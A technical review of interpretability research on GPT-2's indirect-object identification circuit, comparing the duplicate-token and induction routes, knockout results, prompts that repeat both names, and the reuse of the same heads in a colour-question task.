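In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of the criticized training method, reject the term "illusion". They argue that the test can also reject a genuine direction. In the small network they use as an example, the third unit carries the signal, but once the part of its direction that the output ignores is removed, a patch from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

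However, this result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. The definition of the patch requires a unit-length direction, and rescaling to unit length makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network has a single output and only one direction affects it. The small network shows how the illusion arises but is too simple for evaluating the test. In GPT-2 small, the test does separate the two trained directions.

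Wu and colleagues also object to measuring a patch's success by the share of logit difference it removes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of the logit difference without changing the answer. The objection matters less for this task, where the average logit difference is about 3.5. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect even though the answer rarely changes.

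Their own measurements, which use the share of patched runs that give the predicted answer, confirm that the signal appears at END in layer 8. A trained direction scored 11% in the residual stream before the layer, 48% in the output of the layer's attention heads and about 70% after the layer. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%. Leaving out head 8.6 or head 8.10 lowered the full set's score the most, as expected from the 2022 circuit, but the two together scored less than 20%.

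This appears to conflict with the result that one component of head 8.10 can reverse a name mover's attention. The results probably differ because the interventions differed in strength. *Talking Heads* could multiply the component's direction until the attention changed, while Wu and colleagues inserted only values that occur in other sentences. At its normal strength, one head shifts the logit difference too little to change the answer, so several must act together. The knockouts of the four S-inhibition heads also support this.

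Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, avoid training on the answer by using no labels. Their method divides the residual stream into subspaces that are as independent as possible. They then changed one piece of information in the prompt at a time and measured how concentrated the effect of patching was in a few subspaces, on a scale where 0 means an even spread. The scores were 0.89, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.50 on four tests based on the Mary-and-John circuit, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for a random division. This is independent evidence that the circuit keeps different pieces of information in partly separate subspaces, although a subspace can have many dimensions.

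Wu and colleagues trained a single direction on the residual streams of all 16 tokens before END, taken together at layer 7, and it scored only 3%. They conclude that name position emerges only in layer 8. This result is harder to reconcile with the route through S2, because the duplicate-token and induction heads should already have written name position there by then.

The search could have missed it for at least two reasons. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 read S2 during layer 7, so a patch at S2 after that layer would reach only heads 8.6 and 8.10, and half of the S-inhibition heads would keep their original output. The position of S2 also varies between templates, because the sentences have different lengths before and after it, and a direction for a fixed block of 16 tokens may not follow it. Training a direction at S2 itself, after layer 6 and with the templates aligned, would test whether the position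 signal is already one-dimensional when the duplicate-token and induction heads pass it on.

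## Why induction heads do the same job

Heads 5.5 and 6.9, two of the four heads that supply the S-inhibition heads with the position signal, are induction heads rather than duplicate-token heads. They attend from the second "John" (S2) to "went", the word after the first "John", because two earlier heads have copied information about the name there. This route takes one more step than the duplicate-token route, but it also ends at S2, where the S-inhibition heads read the signal.

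### The route through the word after the name

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the steps are:

1. At "went", the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to "John", one place back, and write information about that name into the residual stream.
2. At the second "John", the induction heads compute a query that depends on the current token. The key at "went" now contains a trace of "John" and matches the query.
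3. The induction heads attend to "went" and copy what they read there to the second "John".
4. The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" to the second "John" and pick up the result.

Both routes compare the name with itself. Write $e_S$ for the subject's token vector, $M$ and $M'$ for the QK matrices of a duplicate-token head and an induction head, $A$ for the OV matrix of a previous-token head, and $a$ for the weight that this head gives to S1 from the next position. Leaving out layer normalisation, the MLPs and all other contributions, the two scores are

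$$s_{S2,\,S1} \approx \frac{e_S^\top M\, e_S}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad s_{S2,\,S1+1} \approx \frac{a\; e_S^\top M' A\, e_S}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

In the second formula, one copy of the name has passed through $A$ and is one position later. If the previous-token head attends elsewhere, $a$ is near zero and the match disappears. Unlike an induction head, a duplicate-token head can work in layer 0, because the first formula needs no earlier head.

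Wang and colleagues found heads 2.2 and 4.11 by patching the paths from earlier heads to the induction heads' keys at the word after S1. Patching these two caused the main drops in logit difference, and they have the two highest previous-token scores in the model on random tokens. Wang and colleagues did not check the weights, so it is still an assumption that $M'A$ gives a high score to every name paired with itself.

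*Weights Read and Write Features* examines the weights more directly but does not settle the point. In head 5.5, it found a query component that fires on names and a key component that fires on tokens following names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. But each component contributes a single number times a fixed direction, so the pair's score is a product of one number for the current token and one for the earlier position. This product can favour words that follow names, but it cannot test whether two names are the same, so it would score "and" after "Mary" about as highly as "went" after "John". Other components must match the names, and the decomposition did not isolate one for "the token after John".

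| | Duplicate-token route | Induction route |
|---|---|---|
| Heads at S2 | 0.1, 3.0, and less sharply 0.10 | 5.5, 6.9, and less sharply 5.8, 5.9 |
| Attention target | S1 | the token after S1 |
| Layers at S2 | 0 and 3 | 5 and 6 |
| Earlier heads needed for the match | none | 2.2 and 4.11, at the token after S1 |

The two weaker induction heads are less clear cases. Head 5.8 attends more to the word after S1 than to any other token except the start token, but with a weight below 0.1. Head 5.9 also attends to tokens before S1.

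### What the induction heads pass on

Induction heads usually help predict the next token. After "A B … A", they attend to B and raise its score. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do this on repeated random tokens. On that text, both are among the five heads with the highest induction scores and among the 20 that contribute most to the next token's score. In the Mary-and-John sentence, this behaviour would favour "went" after the second "John", although the next word is "gave".

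That prediction is irrelevant to the task because the model chooses between "Mary" and "John" at END. A head's output at S2 can affect the logits at END only if a later head carries it there. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the output of the induction heads as a pointer to S1 and a signal that the name is repeated. They did not investigate how the output encodes the pointer.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* studied the encoding by setting the features of layer 5 to zero one at a time. Three features mattered for the answer, and all three fire on repeated tokens whose earlier copy came before or after "and". To check whether these features depend on the word "and" or only record order, such as "this is the second name", the study replaced the output of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with output from sentences that were identical except that "alongside" replaced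 "and". Only 43% of the logit difference survived, compared with 93% in the test that kept "and" and changed nearly everything else.

The word itself therefore matters, and the distance between the two Johns matters little, at least for what these two layers contribute. If the subject comes first, an induction head only has to copy the "and". If the subject comes second, the word after it varies with the template, so the model would have to treat anything other than "and" as a sign of the second position, or use information that other heads have brought to that token from further back. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities. It also replaced the output of all 24 heads in the two layers, so it doesn't test heads 5.5 and 6.9 alone.

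The two routes may therefore supply information in different forms. A duplicate-token head in the first layer can pass on only token and position vectors, while an induction head can also pass on the word that followed the name. *Weights Read and Write Features* finds that an induction component of head 5.5 and the repeat component of head 3.0 feed the same two value components of S-inhibition head 8.6. Both also feed one of head 8.6's key components, and removing that component together with its query partner strongly reduced the head's attention to S2. This fits poorly with the path patching result that head 3.0 hurts the task through the keys, though that result covers all four S-inhibition heads together.

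### How much each route contributes

Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads from the isolated circuit, which has a logit difference of about 3.1, and then put back one head at a time:

| Heads removed | Logit difference left | After putting one head back |
|---|---|---|
| Induction: 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 | 2.12 with 5.5; 1.46 with 6.9 |
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 | 2.28 with 4.11; 1.75 with 2.2 |

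Head 5.5 alone recovers just over half of what the four induction heads contribute, and head 6.9 recovers a little under a quarter. Wang and colleagues measured the weaker heads in a circuit without the two negative name movers, which has a logit difference of 4.07. Also removing 5.9 lowered it to 3.33, and removing 5.8 instead lowered it to 3.83. Removing both previous-token heads lowers the circuit's logit difference by about 1.8, slightly less than the 2.1 drop from removing the induction heads. Most of the induction heads' contribution therefore depends on the previous-token heads, as the mechanism requires.

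Without the three duplicate-token heads, the logit difference was 0.60, so the circuit depends on them slightly more than on the induction heads. It depends heavily on both, so neither route can fully replace the other. Removing each route separately lowers the logit difference by amounts that add up to about 4.6. If the two contributed independently, that sum should be no more than about 3.1, assuming that a circuit with no information about the repeat has a logit difference near zero. Each route therefore contributes more when the other is working.

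One possible reason is that the knockout method replaces outputs with their averages over sentences without a repeat, so the S-inhibition heads may receive something like a "no repeat" signal from one route and a repeat signal from the other. Another is that the induction heads depend on the duplicate-token heads.

The figures might overstate the effect of removing heads if other heads in the full model can take over. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing each class of heads from both the full model and the circuit, and the results differed little for every class. Without its induction heads, the full model should therefore also fall far below its usual 3.56, so other heads are unlikely to compensate much for the loss of either route. By contrast, the full model loses only 5% without its name movers.

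The circuit did worse when Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to find sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model as differently as possible. The differences reached 3.09. Each of the four sets they list includes at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head. The smallest contains heads 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11. Only one set includes a duplicate-token head, 3.0. This suggests that the published circuit is least complete around the induction route, and that the full model has some other way to do part of that route's work. But the sets mix several types of head, three of the four include a negative name mover, and the score ignores the direction of the difference, so the search can't identify the missing part.

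### Explanations for having both

The knockouts give only weak support to the most obvious explanation, redundancy. Removing spare heads should have little effect, but removing either route takes away at least two-thirds of the circuit's logit difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, could favour spare heads, but they offer this as a guess about the backup name movers. They also doubt that training would select perfectly redundant parts, and they expect apparent redundancy to be more common when researchers study only a small part of what a model does.

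That second point suggests a different explanation, that the heads behave alike on these sentences but differently on other text. There is direct evidence of this for the induction heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 on random sequences, varying the number of matching tokens before the predicted one. Head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7 even when only one token matched. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with two or more. The study then took examples with two matching tokens from the training distribution and changed the earlier one. The induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

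This difference probably explains why the circuit includes 5.5 and not 5.1. In all 15 templates, the token before S1 differs from the token before S2. For example, a comma or "When" might come before the first "John" and a full stop before the second. Only the name matches, so detecting the repeat requires a head that needs just one matching token.

The duplicate-token heads and induction heads could also be specialised for different cases. No head in Balogh's count belongs to both types. The fuzzy duplicate-token head 0.10 finds repeats only over a short range, whereas the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 find their targets 99 tokens back on the random sequences. But the two mentions in the Mary-and-John sentences are close together, so range can't explain why the model uses both routes there.

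The best-supported explanation is that the circuit reuses heads that also serve another purpose. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 predict repeated sequences even in text with no names or grammar, so they are useful outside the task of identifying who receives a gift. When a name repeats, they attend to the word after its first mention, and their output depends on where that mention was. The heads produce this output whether or not the circuit uses it, so later layers can use it without extra computation to produce it. It is still an inference that the heads developed for next-word prediction first and the circuit came to use them afterwards.

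Fine-tuning gives a limited check on whether the task itself favours having several heads for one job. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences. The logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. The circuit grew, with additional heads taking on roles that existing heads already had. Removing the original groups of heads also hurt the fine-tuned circuits more than the original one, but they measured the absolute change, which would be larger anyway when the starting value is several times as high. The results are evidence that training on this task tolerates overlapping heads, but they don't show why GPT-2 small had two routes to begin with.

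### Inputs that would separate the two routes

Ordinary Mary-and-John sentences give both routes what they need, so a change of input has to affect one more than the other.

The most direct test is to change the word after each name. In "When Mary, tired, and John, hungry, went to the store, John gave a drink to", a comma follows both names. A duplicate-token head at the second "John" can still attend to S1. An induction head can still match "John", but it reads a comma whichever name repeats, so it can no longer use the presence or absence of "and" to tell whether the repeated name came first or second. If the induction heads contributed less while the duplicate-token heads contributed as much as before, the copied word would be an important part of the pointer. If neither contribution fell, the induction heads would have to get the position from something else stored at the comma.

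With a hundred tokens between the two mentions of "John", head 0.10 would probably miss the first one, while heads 0.1 and 3.0 and the sharp induction heads should still find their targets, as they do at that distance on random tokens. The induction route would then probably account for more of the total. Testing this would require filler text without other names, because they would change the task.

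A longer match would instead activate more induction heads. If "Captain John" appears in both places, two tokens match, and head 5.1 should start attending to the word after the first "John". The duplicate-token heads get no new information from the longer match, since "John" still has only one earlier copy. Knocking out 5.1 on sentences with and without "Captain" would show whether the S-inhibition heads can use its output too.

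### Do duplicate-token heads affect the induction heads?

Wang and colleagues treat the two routes as parallel, but *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes them as connected, with duplicate-token heads influencing the queries of the induction heads. It reports that an effect starting in head 3.0 "cascades" to heads 5.5 and 5.9. If the connection exists, knocking out the duplicate-token heads also weakens the induction route, which would help explain why the losses from removing the two groups add up to more than the total.

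The order of the layers allows this, because heads 0.1 and 3.0 write at S2 before layer 5 reads there. A mechanism of this kind is also known in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues that describes induction through queries. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the first copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head uses that position to attend to the token after it. A duplicate-token head would be a natural candidate for the earlier head.

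Wang and colleagues looked for such a connection by patching the paths from earlier heads to the induction heads' queries at S2, and found no significant effect. This is easy to explain, because the induction heads can already match the token at S2, "John", with the "John" that the previous-token heads have put into the key at "went". But the test measured the effect on the logit difference, so it could miss a change in attention too small to affect the answer. Path patching also holds all other heads fixed, so it excludes any influence that passes through another head.

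The evidence for a connection is indirect. It comes from comparing the heads' attention in the full model and in the isolated circuit on sentences in which both names repeat. In the full model, heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9 attend about equally to the earlier occurrences of both names. In the circuit, all three attend more to the subject. The study's claim that the shift in 3.0 causes the shifts in 5.5 and 5.9 is an inference, and the study does not report patching from 3.0 into their queries.

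Another explanation is that the circuit keeps the previous-token heads only at the word after the subject's first mention and knocks them out at the word after the other name. The keys at that second word no longer identify the other name, so an induction head would attend to it less even if the duplicate-token heads had no influence on its query. Head 6.9 strongly favours the subject in both the full model and the circuit, so it provides no sign of a cascade. The study's description of the inputs is hard to rely on because it has previous-token heads affecting the induction heads' values, whereas Wang and colleagues used path patching and found the effect in the keys.

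A method that traces all of a head's influence could detect an indirect connection that path patching misses. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, passes both parts forward through the network, and compares their sizes at the receiving head. But the score combines direct and indirect effects and doesn't show whether they help or hurt the task. The method also treats a head's output as a whole, so a high score from head 3.0 to head 5.5 would not show that the influence ran through the queries.

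For ordinary Mary-and-John sentences, the path patching result is the stronger evidence because it tested the queries separately. A more sensitive test would patch heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 together into the queries of 5.5 and 6.9, leave the keys unchanged, and measure how much attention the induction heads still give to "went".

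## Sentences in which both names are repeated

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit drops every name that occurs more than once and outputs the one that remains. This works on the usual prompts because only the subject's name repeats. Inserting "Mary was happy" into the usual example, just before John gives the drink, makes both names occur twice. The rule then leaves no name to output, though a human reader would still answer "Mary".

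If GPT-2 small applied the rule and marked both names equally strongly, the logit difference would be near zero and the model would choose the wrong name about half the time. If the model relied on grammar and ignored repetition, the extra "Mary" would not hurt its performance. The measured results lie between these two predictions.

### An extra mention of the recipient

Wang and colleagues wrote the first prompts of this kind to test whether knowing the circuit would help them mislead the model. Into the middle of their usual templates, they inserted one of five short, unrelated sentences about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day". In a control set, the inserted sentence was about the subject instead, so "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

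| Prompt | Answer by the rule | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mary | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | Mary | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | none | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

Adding a sentence about Mary lowers the odds in her favour from about 35 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. In the control, adding a sentence about John does no harm, so the extra sentence alone is not the cause. The rule can't explain why the model still prefers the right name in three sentences out of four.

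Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to both the second "Mary" and the second "John" in these prompts. Neither the ordinary prompts nor the reference prompts for their knockouts contain a second "Mary", so they left the pattern for future work. They also conceded that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) later got a similar result when they inserted "Mary was talking on the phone" at the same place in the usual example. GPT-2 small was right on 68.4% of 500 such prompts, compared with 98.8% and 99.6% on the two ordinary name orders. The much larger Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.8% and 100%, so the sentence is not inherently ambiguous.

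Their test set also includes the opposite case, in which the rule gives an answer but GPT-2 small often fails to predict it. In one example, Mary, John and Sam go to the store, and then John and Mary give someone a drink, so only "Sam" is unrepeated. The model was right 60.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the rule, because the circuit would have to suppress two names at once, and its S-inhibition heads may be unable to do that even if the duplicate-token heads mark both.

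### DoubleIO and TripleIO

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Nainani and colleagues, made such prompts the main test of whether the circuit generalises. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the recipient twice before the end, as in the "Mary was happy" sentence, and their TripleIO prompts mention her three times. The subject occurs twice in both. They measured the logit difference of the full model and of the isolated circuit:

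| Prompt | Full model | Isolated circuit | Circuit minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | −0.36 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 0.60 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 1.94 |

Each additional "Mary" makes the full model less certain but barely affects the circuit, which does slightly better on TripleIO than on ordinary prompts. The circuit is supposed to implement a rule that gives no answer when both names are repeated, so it should have done worse than the model or failed outright.

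Wang and colleagues measured the absolute gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. It grows from 0.36 on ordinary prompts to 0.60 on DoubleIO and 1.94 on TripleIO, so by this measure the circuit describes the model less well with each extra mention of the indirect object. Another common score divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which gives 90%, 128% and 258% on the same prompts. A reader who treats any score of 100% or more as a pass could mistake the last two for successes.

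One extra mention causes a drop of 1.36 in these prompts but 2.32 in those of Wang and colleagues. The two sets use different inserted sentences, and possibly different templates, so the size of the drop depends on more than how many times "Mary" appears.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises well, because the model reuses all the circuit's heads on the new prompts and only adds input connections to them. Rai and colleagues found less generalisation. They searched automatically for a separate circuit for each of several variants of the task, then tested each circuit on the other variants. In six of the seven pairs of variants they compared in GPT-2 small, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in the seventh pair neither did. The two findings are compatible if the variants share heads but connect them differently, since the automatic search selects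 connections rather than whole heads.

### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues call the reason for the circuit's advantage "S2 hacking", after the position of the subject's second mention. They trace it mainly through duplicate-token head 3.0 and S-inhibition head 8.6. The advantage comes from how one isolates a circuit. Wang and colleagues defined theirs as heads at particular positions. Duplicate-token and induction heads count only at S2, previous-token heads only at the word after S1, and all other heads only at END. Everything else receives its average output over reference sentences with no repeated name. In the "Mary was happy" sentence, this has the following consequences:

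1. In the full model, the duplicate-token heads attend from the second "Mary" to the first about as strongly as from the second "John" to the first. Both second mentions therefore carry a repeat signal.
2. The S-inhibition heads, including 8.6, can read either signal from END. The one at "John" steers the name movers away from John, and the one at "Mary" steers them away from Mary.
3. Isolating the circuit replaces the output of every head at the second "Mary" with an average. The MLPs still run there, and the token itself is still "Mary", but no head reports that it is a repeat.
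4. Head 3.0, which treats the two names about equally in the full model, now favours the subject.
5. When head 8.6 reads from END, S2 is the only position that still carries a repeat signal from the duplicate-token heads. The name movers avoid John, and the circuit outputs "Mary".

The fourth step needs an explanation, because head 3.0 is part of the circuit. It probably happens because head 3.0's queries depend on earlier layers. The circuit keeps heads 0.1 and 0.10, which feed 3.0, at S2 but replaces them with averages at the second "Mary". Heads 0.1 and 0.10 show no such shift, because first-layer heads read only the token and position vectors, which no knockout changes. Nainani and colleagues also think that a shift in the induction heads starts with head 3.0, but the evidence for that link is disputed.

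The knockout therefore adds information that the model doesn't have. Keeping the heads only at S2 requires knowing which name is the subject, and that is nearly the same as knowing the answer. This makes no difference on ordinary prompts, where S2 is the only position at which a name repeats, so keeping the heads there is the same as keeping them wherever a name repeats. On DoubleIO prompts the other name repeats too, and keeping the heads only at S2 removes the conflicting signal from that repeat.

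A fairer comparison would keep the duplicate-token and induction heads at both second mentions, and the previous-token heads after both first mentions. If the circuit's score then fell to about 2.1, the same 26 heads would account for the model's behaviour. If it fell to near zero, that would mean heads outside the circuit help the model choose between two names that are both marked as repeated.

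S2 hacking does not explain every number in the table. If the circuit received only the signal at S2, its score should be the same for all three kinds of prompt, but it falls by 0.40 on DoubleIO and rises again on TripleIO. The rise might occur because the name movers have more unmarked copies of "Mary" to attend to, but then the score should also rise on DoubleIO.

### The circuit is also too accurate on ordinary prompts

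The same thing happens in milder form when only the subject's name repeats. GPT-2 small occasionally prefers the wrong name on ordinary prompts, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the published circuit makes the same mistakes. The model was wrong on 884 of 100,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit chose the right name on the other 85% of the model's errors. Its overall score was still high, at 0.956 of the model's performance.

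Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the circuit was missing. They considered 3,574 ways of adding one head at one position, chose 63 with a greedy search, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, on which the model made 225 errors. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on sentences the model got right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

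The additions recovered 137 errors, and the study found two mechanisms behind them. The larger one acts through the S-inhibition heads. Patching only the change in what these heads read at S2 into the name movers' queries in the original circuit reproduced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 sentences. Part of the change comes from the object in the sentence. Replacing information about the original object, such as "bone", with information from a sentence about a "snack" restored the right answer on 107 of the 137. In 68 of those cases, the correction disappeared when the S-inhibition heads kept their earlier output. A word unrelated to either name can therefore alter how strongly the model avoids the subject.

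The smaller mechanism involves the duplicate-token heads at the first "Mary". The additions at this position include heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10, all from the first layer. They change the name movers' keys there, and patching those keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. In an ordinary prompt this "Mary" has no earlier copy, so heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 must write information about the current token or its surroundings, as expected of heads that attend mostly to the current token when there is no match. The published circuit leaves out this mechanism because it keeps duplicate-token heads only at S2.

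An earlier test by Variengien, who co-wrote the 2022 study, gave a much lower estimate of how much the circuit explains. It allowed all paths into the circuit's main inputs, such as the queries of the duplicate-token heads at S2, but kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit. The logit difference was 0.83, or 22% of the original, with a very wide spread of ±64 percentage points. Variengien guessed that the circuit is still one of the best small sets of paths for describing the task, but that many other paths, which are hard to describe briefly, also matter. The usual figure of 87% thus depends partly on a method of removing the rest of the model that favours the circuit, and S2 hacking is an extreme example of that effect.

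### "Mary Park"

An inserted sentence such as "Mary was happy" both repeats the token "Mary" and makes Mary the subject of a clause. The forum post *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't* separates the repetition from the subject role by putting the recipient's name into a place name. Test prompts have the form "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and control prompts use a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of single-token names gave 128 matched pairs of sentences.

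The logit difference was on average only 0.23 lower with "Mary Park" than with the neutral name. The model preferred the right name in 94.5% of the test sentences and 95.4% of the controls, a difference of about one sentence in 128. The drop in logit difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0024), but it varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the differences were normally distributed, the extra "Mary" would have raised the logit difference in nearly four pairs out of ten.

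The duplicate-token heads attended from "Mary" in the place name "Mary Park" back to the first "Mary" with an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57, about as much as for a repeated subject. From the neutral word, the average weight was at most 0.001. This is good evidence that the heads match tokens and do not track people, a distinction the ordinary prompts can't test.

The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to S2. One didn't change, and two shifted noticeably towards the place name but still preferred S2. The name movers still attended mainly to the recipient. The negative name movers shifted towards the extra "Mary" much more than the ordinary name movers did, and the post has no explanation for this.

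So a repeat signal at a second position does little harm unless the S-inhibition heads read it. The drop of 0.23 is about a tenth of the 2.32 drop Wang and colleagues found when the extra "Mary" was the subject of its own sentence. The post includes no patching, so it can't establish that the S-inhibition heads' stable attention explains the small drop. An extra "Mary" also gives the name movers one more copy to attend to, which would raise the score for the right name and hide some of the harm from the repeat signal. The post has had no replies to its request for corrections to its reading of the original claim and for suggestions of what evidence to collect next.

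### Choosing between two marked names

The duplicate signal marks any repeated token, and in the full model it marks both names, so it can't by itself determine which one to avoid. It seems to do so in the ordinary task only because the subject is the only name that repeats.

The S-inhibition heads are the most likely place for the choice, since they read from both positions. Their output can be treated as a mixture, with a share $w$ of the signal from the second "John" and $1-w$ from the second "Mary". The second of these inverts both the name and the position that the name movers should avoid. The formula fitted earlier to the position and token signals, with its added constant, then gives

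$$\text{logit difference} \approx 3.30\,(2w - 1) + 0.28$$

A difference of 2.12, as for DoubleIO, corresponds to a $w$ of 0.78, and the 1.23 reported by Wang and colleagues corresponds to 0.64. Equal shares, with a $w$ of 0.5, would leave a difference of only 0.28. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the extra "Mary" changes nothing else, but it suggests that the signal from the subject's second mention is between two and four times as strong as the other.

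S2, the second "John", could have the greater weight for at least two reasons. It is the subject of "gave", and it is the last name in the prompt. Both are true in all the prompts above, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of grammar from that of recency. A sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John, who had come with Mary, gave a drink to" would separate them, because the second "Mary" comes after the second "John". If recency matters most, GPT-2 small should do much worse on this sentence than on DoubleIO.

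The grammatical explanation fits the place-name result better, because "Mary" is not a subject in "Mary Park", while in "Mary had a good day" it starts a sentence, as the second "John" often does. But the comparison uses different templates, and nobody has tested the same template with the name in both roles.

Part of the preference for the subject could arise before the S-inhibition heads. Induction head 6.9 strongly favours the subject even in the full model. If 6.9 sends the S-inhibition heads a stronger position signal at the second "John" than at the second "Mary", the two marks are already unequal when they reach those heads. Patching 6.9 at each of these positions in DoubleIO prompts would measure the difference.

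The choice of names also matters, especially when the average margin is small. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* ran the model on all of the roughly nine million possible prompts from the original word lists with the subject's name first. The wrong name scored higher in 1.348% of them, and the failures clustered on certain names. With Lisa as the subject and Katie as the recipient, the average logit difference was 0.02, compared with 1.82 for Lisa and other recipients. If an extra mention of the recipient reduced the logit difference in these sentences by 2.32, as it does on average, the model would get most sentences with Lisa as the subject wrong. Some of the 23.4% may therefore reflect names on which the model was already close to failing.

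Another control would show how much of the drop in logit difference comes from duplicate detection. In "When Mary and John went to the store, she had a good day. John gave a drink to", the inserted clause is still about Mary, but her name is not repeated. If the logit difference stayed near 3.5, the drop in the earlier prompts would come from the repeated token. If it fell to about 1.2, the drop would come from the extra attention to Mary as a person, and the duplicate-token heads would have little to do with it.

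## The same heads in other tasks

In the Mary-and-John task, the repeated name is the one to avoid, but in a question about something mentioned earlier, the repeated word points to the answer. The same duplicate-token heads could serve both cases if later heads used their output differently. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this idea in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, because GPT-2 small did poorly on their question task.

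### The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues first repeated the 2022 analysis on 1,000 sentences about two people and a gift. GPT-2 medium preferred the correct name in all of them. Path patching backwards from the output identified mover heads such as 15.14 and 16.15, then three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) that affect the movers' queries, and then duplicate-token and induction heads that affect the inhibition heads' values. The study shortens "S-inhibition" and "name mover" to "inhibition" and "mover". The order of the stages and the kinds of connection match those in GPT-2 small.

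The main difference is the single negative mover head, 19.1. It attends to the subject's second mention and lowers the score of the wrong name, whereas the negative mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. Measured by path patching, head 19.1 contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

The counterpart prompts also differ from those used in 2022. In the study's example, "Robert gave a ring to" becomes "Matthew gave a ring to", so both versions repeat a name. Patching therefore can't detect a signal that only marks that some name has repeated. The duplicate-token heads it finds must write something that depends on which name repeats or where its earlier copy is.

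### Colored Objects: a repeat that marks the answer

The question task, Colored Objects, is a simplified version of one from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt starts with a solved example about three other objects, which makes the model answer with a colour. One prompt then lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", asks "What color is the pencil?" and ends with "A:". The right answer is "Blue".

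The prompts draw on 17 household objects and eight colours, and no object or colour occurs twice in the same list. GPT-2 medium always predicted one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Merullo and colleagues describe the following process:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the first "pencil" or to the token after it.
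2. Three "content gatherer" heads, 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, attend from the final colon to the second "pencil" and copy information from there.
3. This information changes the queries of the mover heads, which attend to the colour words and copy the one with the most attention.

Blocking the content gatherers' attention from the colon to the question cut accuracy to 35%, close to a random choice among the three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking only the content gatherers' attention to the second "pencil" was enough to cause the fall, but blocking their attention to the word "color" did not lower accuracy.

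Path patching into the content gatherers' values at the second "pencil" identified the duplicate-token and induction heads. The heads with the largest effects also scored highly as duplicate-token or induction heads on repeated random tokens, so the evidence for these labels isn't limited to this task. But the study did not knock out the two types separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

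What these heads pass on is also unclear. The colour comes before the object, so a comma follows both the first "pencil" and "necklace", and the next token can't identify the object the way "and" helps to identify the first name in the Mary-and-John sentences. A duplicate-token head can read from the first "pencil" directly. By layer 6, an earlier head may have copied "blue" to that position, and head 6.4 could carry that colour, or the object's place in the list, to the question.

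| Stage in GPT-2 medium | Mary and John | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the repeat | duplicate-token and induction heads, at the subject's second mention | largely the same heads, at the object's second mention |
| Carrying the result to the last token | inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | content gatherers 11.6, 11.7, 12.15 |
| Effect on the mover heads | less attention to the repeated name | more attention to the repeated object's colour |
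| Copying the answer | 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others | largely the same heads |
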